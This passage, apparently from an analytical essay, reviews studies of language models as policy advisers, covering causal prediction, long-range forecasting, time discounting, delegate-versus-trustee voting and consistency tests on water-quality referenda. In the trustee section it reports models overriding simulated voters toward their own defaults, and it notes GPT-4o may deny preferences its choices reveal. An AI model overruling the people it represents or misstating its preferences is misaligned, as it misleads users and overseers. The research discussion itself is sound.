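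That total is hard to interpret. Fourteen of the policies came with a yes-or-no question, and the language models got 98.7% of these right. But the correct answer to all 14 was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The other 26 questions offered a choice of increase, decrease or no significant change, and the models got 69.3% of these right.

On those 26 questions, the language models did no worse on counter-intuitive policies (69%) than on obvious ones (68.2%). The paper's evidence for a special weakness is that prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious policies but only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. The counter-intuitive group has only eight policies. The models averaged about 79% on six of them, but scored 39% on the daycare fines and 38% on laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Researchers still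 debate the effect of the handgun laws, so some answers marked wrong on that question may reflect a different reading of the evidence.

The wording of the questions could explain many of the errors. Each one asks what would have happened if the policy had *not* been introduced, so the language model has to work out the policy's effect and then reverse it. When the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". Skipping the reversal would produce this pattern, and would also explain the low score on obvious policies. The questions also leave the comparison unclear. For California's anti-smoking programme, the correct answer is "increase", because smoking would have been higher without it. But smoking was already falling across the United States, so someone who compared with the year before could sensibly answer "decrease". Asking each question in both directions would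 help separate errors caused by the wording from mistakes about the policy itself.

GPT-5.2 scored 94.5% on the eight counter-intuitive cases, and GPT-4.1 scored 43.2%. Across all 40 policies, GPT-5.2 scored 96.3%, while three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine scored between 63% and 65%.

### Predicting the results of experiments

In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested predictions for 276 experiments that economists had run in real settings, on subjects such as job discrimination and household finance. For each of 1,261 conclusions, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a description of the experiment and asked it to choose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. It chose the true one 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. If most of the true conclusions report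 some effect, though, guessing between only the first two options would score about 50%.

GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so Chen and colleagues compared accuracy by year of publication to check for memorised results. Accuracy was highest for papers published in 2024. They take this as a sign that memorisation had little effect, but economics papers often circulate as drafts for years before a journal publishes them. A better check would use the date each result first became public.

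Human forecasters offer a rough comparison. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected predictions from 863 academic experts about seven large randomised experiments to test whether they could tell which of two policies would have the larger effect. Individual experts were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts had to compare two policies that might both work, which can be harder than saying whether one of them works at all, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-4o is the better forecaster.

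Averaging the predictions of 30 experts raised the success rate to 86%. Asking one language model repeatedly doesn't have the same benefit. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%. GPT-4o was also consistent when it attempted each conclusion in the field experiments 20 times. It was nearly always right on 71% of the conclusions and nearly always wrong on 18%.

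### Extending a three-year result over decades

Most measured effects cover a few years, so using them to judge a long-run policy takes further assumptions. The most important is how long the effect lasts. Suppose a road costs $20 million, and a study finds that it raised local income by $1 million in its first year. If the gain then shrinks by a share f each year and the discount rate is r, the present value of the gains in millions of dollars is

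1 / (r + f)

With r at 2%, a gain that never fades is worth $50 million, and one that fades by 10% a year is worth $8.3 million. The road breaks even if the gain fades by 3% a year.

A three-year study can hardly distinguish these cases. In the third year, the gain would be $1 million without fading, $941,000 with fading of 3% and $810,000 with fading of 10%. If the study's standard error is $150,000, its estimate could easily come from any of the three cases. A language model might therefore predict the study's result perfectly and still give bad advice about the road.

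Conditions also have to stay similar enough for the effect to continue. Forecasting a policy's effect in 2060 resembles the *EconCausal* task of applying a finding from one setting to another, except that nobody can describe the second setting. The effect may also change as the policy grows. Job training can help the first thousand people partly by moving them ahead of others in the queue for jobs, and that advantage disappears if everyone gets the training. Lee and colleagues record only the sign of an effect, so a road that adds $10 to local income gets the same plus as one that adds $1 million.

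Researchers have tried to measure some policies' effects over decades. One of the 40 policies in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* is the legalisation of abortion in the United States, which some economists think reduced crime. Any such effect would appear only when the children who were not born would have reached their teens. Many other things changed in those years, and economists still dispute the finding. Answer keys tend to be less certain for effects that take longer to appear.

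A tester can still ask how fast the road's effect would have to fade for the road to stop being worthwhile, and check whether open-ended answers give a reasoned estimate of how long the effect will last.

### Forecasts scored 25 years later

Old forecasts are a more direct standard for long-run judgement, but few are good enough to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce results.

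*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits forecasts from 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. By 2022 the researchers could score all of these forecasts.

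On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057, where lower is better. The specialists also beat a formula that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, but faster for borders. Extending forecasts from 5 years to 25 added about 0.04 to the Brier score for nuclear weapons and 0.10 for borders.

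These results show that 25-year forecasts can contain real information, which sceptics had doubted. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, calls the specialists' performance on nuclear weapons a surprise. But the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, eleven of them nuclear specialists. Only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Economic growth or the cost of clean energy over 25 years could be much harder to predict.

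Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A long-range forecasting record can therefore depend heavily on whether a single event happened.

### From short-range accuracy to long-range judgement

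No language model has a 25-year record, so testers must use shorter forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on the probabilities they give to events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. As Epoch AI points out, this rules out contamination. The benchmark also compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions from prediction markets, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time. That system combines several language models with searches for recent information, so a minister using an ordinary chatbot may get worse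 forecasts.

The comparison has a weak point on the human side, because the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024 and the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates from those. According to *The copier line*, their score on market questions rests on only 57 resolved questions. But a separate live tournament gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within what chance could produce. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

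Much of this evidence concerns the near future. Systems join ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after they submit forecasts, so a ranking can depend on events only weeks away. It is uncertain whether skill at these forecasts carries over to forecasts decades ahead.

In the study of old forecasts, accuracy fell more slowly over longer time horizons for nuclear weapons than for borders. Specialists also had an advantage in the shorter forecasts about nuclear weapons, but not in those about borders. This suggests that short-range accuracy on a subject can indicate how far ahead someone can forecast it, though with only two subjects the pattern could be a coincidence.

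A long-range forecast, however, depends on assumptions that a short-range one doesn't test. If a country has a 5% chance of a banking crisis in the next five years, and the risk stays constant, the chance of at least one over 25 years is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. A forecaster can be right about the 5% but wrong to assume the risk will stay constant, and five years of results won't reveal the mistake.

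Good forecasters can also fail when a trend breaks. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of several famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. Changes of that kind are likely to occur during any 50-year policy.

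Policy advice also requires conditional forecasts, which compare what will happen if a government adopts a policy with what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such forecasts about a year earlier, and that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead readers about a policy's effect. Governments tend to pass stimulus packages during recessions, so a good forecaster who hears that a country will pass one should expect a weaker economy, even though the package itself may help.

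The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to measure causal forecasts directly. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on many times, which gives a known causal effect. That effect is known only within the game, and the method has the same limits as any simulated economy.

Short-range accuracy is therefore more useful for rejecting advisers than for approving them. If a language model can't forecast next year's inflation better than a simple trend line, there is little reason to trust its views on inflation in 2050. A model that forecasts it well has passed a necessary test, but its long-run advice still depends on assumptions about persistence and causes that we can't check against next year's figures.

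### Past policies with known outcomes

A tester who doesn't want to wait 25 years could ask about old policies whose results are already known. This risks contamination, because a policy with a 25-year record today began by 2001 and its history is probably in the training data. A policy that starts after training ends won't have a 25-year record until after 2050.

Forecasting has the same problem on a smaller scale. Many developers claim that their systems match the best human forecasters, but according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, most of them tested their systems on questions that had already resolved, and live tests with large samples haven't reliably reproduced the results.

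It is hard to detect when a language model is recalling a study's result from its training data. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* found no link between a study's citation count and how often models got its result right, and takes this as evidence that they weren't simply recalling famous findings. But the paper deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in the training data, so even the least cited may be familiar to the models.

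Lee and colleagues asked language models to identify the source papers for 68 items, given only the context, cause and outcome. Commercial models named the paper's title, an author and the journal 22.7% of the time on average, and open models 0.6%. Models that identified more papers weren't reliably better at predicting the signs of the effects, though a model can memorise a finding without being able to name its source.

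The researchers also tested the models on 101 questions about papers that first appeared after August 2025. Average accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points for commercial models and rose by 1.0 for open ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell by 20.9 points. The new questions differed from the old ones in other ways, so memory may not explain these changes, but the averages suggest that memory accounts for only a modest part of the scores. As with the training-cutoff test on the economists' panel, the evidence is stronger for groups of models than for any single model.

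Even if a tester hides the names and dates, the choice of case can reveal the answer. Researchers remember the Israeli daycare study because its result was surprising, so a language model that had never read it could do well by guessing that any oddly specific question about a small fine has a surprising answer. A fair test would mix famous cases with ones in which the policy had the expected effect.

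New measurements of old policies offer a way around much of this. In the 1990s, for example, an American experiment called Moving to Opportunity gave some poor families vouchers to move to better neighbourhoods. If researchers were about to publish a new follow-up, a tester could first ask language models to predict its results, as Otis did with experts for the vaccination experiment in his sample. The models' training data would include the early results but not the later ones. Such follow-ups are rare, so collecting enough for a reliable score would take years. But each would let the tester check a prediction about effects that took decades to appear soon after the prediction was made.

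## How much weight language models give to the future

A language model could predict a policy's effects in 2076 correctly and still give advice its user would reject, because the advice also depends on how much those effects should count today. Some researchers study this by having language models vote on policies and varying the weight given to later years. Others have a language model choose between money now and more money later, and infer a discount rate from its choices.

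### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish between representatives who act as delegates, voting as their constituents would, and those who act as trustees, voting for what they judge best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, telling the electors of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgement to suit their opinion would be betraying them.

Delegates are easier to test than trustees because their predictions can be checked against citizens' own answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that when fewer than 30% of a population have stated their preferences, adding a language model's predictions gives a better estimate of what the whole population wants. A trustee's judgments can't be checked this way because there is no record of what would be best for a voter over the next 30 years.

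*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and four language models voted on behalf of each of them on 15 policies. Experts largely agree about five of the policies, such as requiring vaccination for school, but have no clear consensus on the other ten, such as raising the minimum wage. Each policy came in two opposite wordings.

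As a delegate, the language model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored the person's wellbeing from 0 to 100 in each of six five-year periods, once for the proposal passing and once for it failing. A program then added up each set of scores:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The vote is yes if the total is higher when the proposal passes. The weight α ranges from 0 to 1. When α is 0, only the first five years count, and when it is 1, all six periods count equally.

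In an invented example, a city proposes a five-year tax to pay for flood defences. If the proposal passes, a voter scores 40 in the first period and 70 in each of the next five. If it fails, the voter scores 60 throughout.

| α | Equivalent δ | Total if it passes | Total if it fails | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.9% | 107.8 | 118.1 | No |
| 0.9 | 2.1% | 298.0 | 281.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0% | 390 | 360 | Yes |

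The vote changes at an α of about 0.71. Because the scores measure welfare, α is equivalent to five years of discounting at the rate of pure time preference (δ). The values of δ that climate economists debate, from roughly zero to 1.5%, correspond to an α between 0.93 and 1. Most of the α scale therefore represents far more impatience than either side of that debate defends.

Fulay and colleagues also tried a simpler method, a weighted average of one short-term and one long-term score. In one case, Claude scored universal healthcare for Maria, a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. It gave 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term if the policy passed, and 75 and 50 if it failed. The trustee vote is therefore no if the short term has more than half the weight, and yes if the long term does. As a delegate, Claude voted no. A high α favours the short term in this formula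 as printed, but the long term in the five-year method. The results below are for the long-term end of both methods.

### What long-term weighting changed

Fulay and colleagues also recorded each language model's default view, which is how it voted when asked whether a policy would benefit society, without reference to any voter. The table compares delegate votes with trustee votes weighted towards the long term. Its last two columns show averages of the figures the researchers published for each wording.

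| | Contested issues: agreement with own default, delegate | Same, trustee | Settled issues: agreement with experts, delegate | Same, trustee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% | 87% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% | 80% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% | 80% | 73% |

On contested issues, all four models moved towards their own default positions. For example, all four supported more immigration by default, and average support for it rose from 59% to 92%.

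The shift varied widely by party and income. Agreement with the default on contested issues rose from 19% to 62% among Republican voters but fell from 92% to 86% among Democrats. It rose from 54% to 76% among people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000. Such a trustee would mostly overrule people who disagree with the language model.

On settled issues, acting as a trustee rather than a delegate greatly increased agreement with experts only for Claude Sonnet, and it reduced agreement for GPT-4o mini. Fulay and colleagues attribute GPT-4o mini's result to unstable answers on genetically modified food and tariffs. Judging by their detailed figures, the more specific problem may be that it tends to approve whatever is proposed. As a trustee, it voted to keep tariffs low every time that was the proposal, and to raise them 97% of the time when that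 was the proposal. Across the five settled issues, it agreed with the experts every time they favoured the proposal as worded, but only 47% of the time when they opposed it, compared with 79% as a delegate.

Claude Haiku did something similar on one issue. As a trustee, it voted for a proposal to allow genetically modified food in every case, and for the opposite proposal, to ban it, in 86% of cases. Using opposite wordings was a good precaution, because with only one of them the model's judgement would have looked either excellent or terrible.

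### Better judgement or a return to the default

Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees can make better-informed decisions on settled issues, but with more bias on contested ones. However, the language models' default views already matched the experts on the settled issues, in every case according to the paper's text and in 39 out of 40 according to its list of votes. A language model that stopped imitating the voter and gave its own opinion would therefore agree with experts more often, without understanding the long run any better. On contested issues it would also move towards its default, as all four models did.

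The one exception among the 40 votes is uninformative because Claude Sonnet opposed both allowing and banning genetically modified food, so it had no clear default to return to.

The trustee votes on carbon emissions support the simpler explanation. The scores are supposed to measure one person's wellbeing over 30 years, and much of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to other people, including many not yet born. Yet support for restricting emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, although a fifth of the voters were 65 or older. The language models may have scored the policy's value to society instead of the voter's welfare.

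A return to the default can't explain everything, though, because it would have raised agreement among Democrats instead of lowering it. Claude Sonnet's default was to oppose raising the minimum wage, and its trustee votes moved slightly away from that position.

Switching from delegate to trustee also changes both the question and the weight on the future. In one published example, Margaret is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65. As a trustee, it scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, against 50 and 40 without it. These scores favour the pension whatever the weights, so her vote changed only because GPT-4o was asked what would be good for her. Comparing low and high values of α on the same scores changes only the weight. Fulay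 and colleagues also make this comparison, and report that more weight on the long term moves votes towards the default on contested issues.

A better test would use policies on which the model's default vote is wrong. The tester could pick policies whose measured effects a language model usually gets backwards, and check whether long-term weighting moves its votes towards the evidence or towards its mistake. The tester could also write proposals that help some voters in the long run and harm others. A trustee that considered each person's interests would vote differently for the two groups instead of returning to its default vote for everyone.

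Even a trustee that passed these tests would face the objection Burke's critics have always made, that people are entitled to make their own mistakes. Fulay and colleagues add that if many people relied on such trustees, a few AI companies would gain a lot of influence over votes. They also call the imaginary voters a serious limitation, since no real person can confirm the predicted votes or the welfare scores.

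### Patience about money

Researchers usually measure patience by offering people a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. By this measure, people are very impatient. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites an average discount rate of about 33% a year for adults, compared with about 5% in macroeconomic models. It also notes that estimates for individuals are very uncertain and vary with context.

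Early GPT models were even more impatient. In *Can LLMs Capture Intertemporal Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants and choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number up to three years later. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and raising the interest rate from 5% to 200% made no difference. GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, but its choices implied discount rates of roughly 170% to 220% a year. When it had to explain its reasoning first, the rates fell to between 120% and 150%. GPT-4 was slightly more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future without a future tense.

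Newer language models look much more patient. *EconEvals* (2025) had 16 of them choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month to five years. The implied interest rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 at 4.9%. Some of the change since 2023 could come from the different task, because the newer models chose for a user in dollars, while the earlier test had models play a survey participant paid in tokens.

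In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard 27-question test and found that language models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a small language model discount the future more steeply and a somewhat larger one less steeply.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also studied how discounting changes with delay. They offered language models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, and for each delay found the later sum that a model valued as much as the immediate $1,000. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve better than the exponential curve of the standard present-value formula. On a hyperbolic curve, a sum t years away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its face value, so the yearly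 discount rate falls as the delay grows. If k is 0.1, waiting one year from today lowers a sum's value by about 9%, while waiting from year 49 to year 50 lowers it by less than 2%.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the hyperbolic curve fitted better as language models became more capable, and they take this to mean that more capable models place considerable weight on the future. The curve's shape alone can't show that, because people also discount hyperbolically, and a hyperbolic curve with a large k gives distant rewards very little value. The result also leaves out language models whose answers were too inconsistent to form a curve.

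### How stable the measured patience is

The evidence on stability is mixed. *EconEvals* found that changing the user's name hardly affected the implied rate, and that differences between the six language models explained 97.9% of the variation. An early study, *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen and Liu, 2025), similarly found that GPT's budget decisions were more consistent than people's, though sensitive to the framing of the question. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the language models it tested didn't discount in an orderly way, so a larger reward or a shorter wait didn't reliably make them more likely to choose the later option.

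The choice of language models may explain some of this conflict, as *EconEvals* found that newer ones were more consistent. Changing a name is also a mild test. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that moving an option to a different place in the list, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, changed how strongly language models preferred one investment to another. These changes rarely reversed the preference unless the two investments were almost equally attractive. That study measured attitudes to risk, but the weakness would also matter for measuring patience, because researchers infer a discount rate from the point at which two options are equally attractive.

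Direct instructions to be patient don't always work either. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 language models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini changed their choices by nearly as much as the test allowed, and GPT-4o's choices shifted in the opposite direction to the instructions. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine living through a disaster. None of the 12 models changed its choices based on whether the person lived in Iran, Europe or the United States.

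Researchers can also change a model's patience without changing the prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered the internal activity of a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 while it was answering, which multiplied the odds of it favouring the long-term answer by about 3.4. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, report that attitudes to risk and time are linked inside language models. A change meant to make a model more cautious might therefore also change its patience.

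Some sensitivity to context is desirable, since a good adviser would adopt a discount rate that the user states. In *EconEvals*, when the prompt gave the user's interest rate, the language models followed it in at least 94% of choices on average.

A good adviser would also respect a stated deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some questions required results within one to five years, a deadline that only the first option could meet. The small Qwen3 still chose the second option about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Several leading systems, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 95–100% of these questions right.

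### Why patience about money doesn't reveal a view of future generations

Choices between sums of money depend on interest rates as well as patience. If a savings account pays 5%, even a user who cares equally about every year of life should choose $100 now over $104 in a year, because saving the $100 will produce $105. GPT-5's 4.9% may therefore be a sensible guess at what the user could earn elsewhere.

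The same user also receives the money on either date, so the choice doesn't weigh one person's welfare against another's the way a social discount rate does. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes choosing a social discount rate as taking a position on how income should be distributed across generations. Someone can spend a bonus the day it arrives and still believe that a death in 2126 is as bad as a death today. Frank Ramsey, after whom the discounting formula is named, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" (*The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, 2025), but he was not objecting to interest on savings.

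A tester also cannot extend a curve from a few years to a century. Under both a hyperbolic curve with a k of 0.1 and an exponential curve with a rate of 8.45%, a sum five years away is worth two-thirds of its face value. The curves never differ by more than two percentage points before then, so data covering 60 months could hardly distinguish them. But $1 million in 100 years is worth about $91,000 today under the hyperbolic curve and about $300 under the exponential one.

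Applying private discount rates to public policy would give odd results. The $100,000 example policy fails even at 3.8%, the lowest rate in *EconEvals*, although it passes at the 2% that many experts favour. The sign of the estimate can also depend on the task, as GPT-5.2's advice on lifetime saving implied a negative δ. *EconEvals* leaves open whether its rates apply in other contexts.

The finance-minister prompt doesn't measure concern for later generations, because it changed the role but still offered a choice between about 20 cents now and 20 cents a few weeks later. The trustee votes are closer to public policy, but they don't measure this concern either, because they add up one voter's own welfare over 30 years.

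### Asking about future generations directly

One approach is to ask models for their opinions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) asks language models about longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a major priority, and classifies the answers as future-focused or present-focused. One question is whether institutions such as commissioners for future generations fit democratic traditions. The answers show a model's attitudes but don't give a value of δ, since someone who thinks that future people count equally might still distrust such commissioners.

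A language model's stated opinions can also differ from its choices. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between many pairs of outcomes, including different numbers of lives saved in different countries. Its choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, though the researchers say it may deny any such preference if asked directly. A model might likewise say that all generations matter equally and then recommend policies that neglect later ones.

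Their method could be adapted to measure how much a language model discounts future deaths. The tester would describe two programmes with the same cost, one preventing 100 deaths this year and the other preventing N deaths in 2126, and vary N until the model changed its choice. That value of N would give the annual discount rate δ, because N = 100 × (1 + δ)^100.

| δ | Deaths prevented in 100 years that match 100 today |
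|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 111 |
| 1% (DICE-2023) | 270 |
| 1.5% (DICE-2016) | 443 |
| 5% | 13,150 |

Using lives instead of dollars removes most of the effect of future people being richer. To rule out other reasons for preferring the present, the question must also specify that both programmes are certain to work, that the people in 2126 will exist, and that nobody can invest the money now to save more lives later. Without the last condition, choosing the present programme could reflect a belief about investment returns.

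The tester should then change who benefits while keeping the date the same. A programme could prevent deaths in 50 years among people who are now ten years old, or among people born 30 years from now. If the language model's answers require saving more lives in the second case, it is discounting people for being unborn, which a single discount rate would not show. The two groups' remaining life expectancy would need to match, since saving the second group at age 20 would usually add more years of life than saving the first at age 60.

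A fixed end date also avoids a mathematical difficulty. The economist Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that, over an endless future, no continuous ranking of outcomes can treat every pair of generations equally and also meet the standard requirement that making some people better off, and nobody worse off, is an improvement. This result might justify a language model's hesitation to treat infinitely many generations equally, but it wouldn't explain the same hesitation over two programmes a century apart.

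Making a forced choice is different from giving advice, so the tester should also ask open questions about real policies, such as where to store nuclear waste, and compare the δ implied by the recommendations with the δ from the table. The tester can mark answers right or wrong only if the question specifies which δ to use. With a δ of 1%, for example, the language model should switch to the later programme at about 270 lives.

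## Consistency tests where there is no answer key

Even when a question doesn't specify δ, some pairs of answers can't both be right. Suppose a language model would give up preventing 100 deaths today to prevent 270 in a century, but not to prevent 300. No rate of pure time preference justifies both choices.

Consistency tests look for such pairs. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, contrasts them with scoring against an answer key and notes that the two methods can give different results. An adviser whose values differ from those behind the key can disagree with it and still be fully consistent, while another can match the key on one decision and be inconsistent elsewhere. The tester also has to specify the standard of consistency, because choices that violate one theory of rational choice may be acceptable under another.

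Computer scientists have used consistency tests where the truth is unknown or arrives late. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives the example of forecasts of the 100-metre world record time, which should never be higher for a later year than for an earlier one. Economists have faced the problem for longer, because they put values on things nobody sells, such as clean rivers and wild animals.

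### How economists judge answers they cannot check

Economists often value unpriced goods with stated-preference surveys, which typically ask people whether they would vote for a policy at a given cost. Many economists initially doubted these surveys. One wrote in 1965, "ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response". *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2016) recounts how the argument intensified after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, when consultants for Exxon compiled evidence that surveys couldn't reliably measure what nature is worth to people who never use it. An American government agency responded by convening an expert panel, whose guidelines shaped later research.

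*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies the concepts from this work to language models. Answers have theoretical validity if they change as theory predicts. For example, people should be less willing to vote for a policy as its price rises, and should value a larger improvement at least as much as a smaller one that it contains. Answers have convergent validity if different ways of measuring the same value agree.

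Criterion validity requires comparing stated values with something closer to the truth, such as real payments. In 1979 two economists compared what goose hunters said they would accept for their permits with how hunters responded to actual cash offers. The stated amounts were about 60% too high. A language model never pays, so Alexander and Kling suggest checking instead whether its statements match its actions.

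A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer. *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation* (Bishop and Boyle, 2019) links reliability to variance and validity to bias. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

Survey researchers also check whether a question rewards honest answers and whether respondents believe their answers could affect a real decision. For a language model, the nearest equivalents are to check whether the set-up rewards telling users what they want to hear and whether the model behaves differently when the stakes appear real. Alexander and Kling didn't test either.

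Alexander and Kling changed the role that the survey assigns, making the language model an adviser so that they could count a failed test of theory as an error. A person who offers less money for more clean water may be tired or confused, or may have odd preferences, but an adviser who tells a household to pay less for a policy that delivers strictly more has made a mistake, whatever the household's values are.

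### The water-quality experiment

The questions came from a published survey of households in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. The survey rates water quality on six levels, from a natural state (Level 1) to extreme degradation (Level 6). Alexander and Kling told each language model that it was advising a four-person household on a referendum about a policy that would improve the water and cost the household a yearly tax for five years. The model could reason freely but had to end with Yes or No.

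Nine scenarios combined three improvements with three regions. The first improvement raised every area by one level, the second brought every area up to at least Level 3, and the third brought every area up to at least Level 2. The regions were the household's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, and the whole study region, which contained the home and was about 25 times as large as either watershed. Six language models each voted ten times on every combination of scenario, tax level (ten levels from $20 to $3,000) and household income ($35,000, $75,000 or $200,000), for a total of 16,200 votes.

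The language models differed most in their response to price. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, which covered the two watersheds at a household income of $75,000. It did so even when the tax was $3,000 a year, or 4% of that income. At that price, the yes share was still 87% for GPT-4o mini but fell to 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra and to zero for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price for the distant watershed but voted yes at almost any price for the household's own watershed.

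For the other tests, Alexander and Kling took the value of a policy to be the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes. Raising all water to Level 2 includes everything that raising it to Level 3 does, so it should never be worth less. It was worth less in only one comparison, by an amount that chance could explain. The distant watershed was worth less than the household's own in all 33 comparisons they could score, and value did not fall as income rose in any of 69 comparisons. The whole region should be worth at least as much as the home watershed inside it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued it lower in five of eight comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every test of theory that could be scored.

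Some of these passes were easy to get. If a language model still votes yes to the larger improvement at $3,000, the highest tax, its votes imply a value above $3,000, so the larger improvement can't come out worth less than the smaller one. If the values of both improvements are above $3,000, the comparison isn't scored. A language model that approves nearly everything therefore has few chances to fail any test except the one for price.

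Alexander and Kling also estimated values by fitting a smooth curve to the votes. The table shows these estimates, in dollars a year, for the one-level improvement at an income of $75,000. A dash means the votes hardly responded to price, so there was no value to estimate.

| | Own watershed | Distant watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original survey | 316 | 165 | 300 |
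| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,155 | 462 | 1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,623 | 925 | 2,066 |
| GPT-4o | 3,156 | 936 | 2,524 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 677 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | – | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | – |

Across all nine scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5's values average about four times the human means, and GPT-5.6 Terra's about six times. The models' values also rise faster with income. Their estimates at $35,000 and $75,000 imply that doubling a household's income would multiply the value by 2 to 4.6, while human surveys usually find much less than a doubling.

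The high values aren't consistency errors, but the human means shouldn't be treated as the right answers. In the original survey, people valued improvements to the whole region slightly less than improvements to their own watershed, for all three types of improvement, although the differences are small enough to be chance. The gap between the language models' values and the human means still matters to anyone taking the advice. A typical household that would pay $316 to improve its own watershed would get advice from either of the two newest language models to accept a tax of $800. The prompt gave the household's size and income but not how much it cared about rivers, so the language models had to fill that in.

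The older language models also gave inconsistent answers when the question changed form. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked for the highest tax worth paying at an income of $100,000. Claude Haiku 4.5's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, yet it approved a $3,000 tax every time for a poorer household. When people answer these two kinds of question differently, the reason can be partly strategic, since open-ended questions don't reward honesty. A language model has no money at stake, so a tendency to say yes is a more likely explanation. Letting Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o reason before giving a figure also multiplied their answers by 2.8 and 2.3, respectively.

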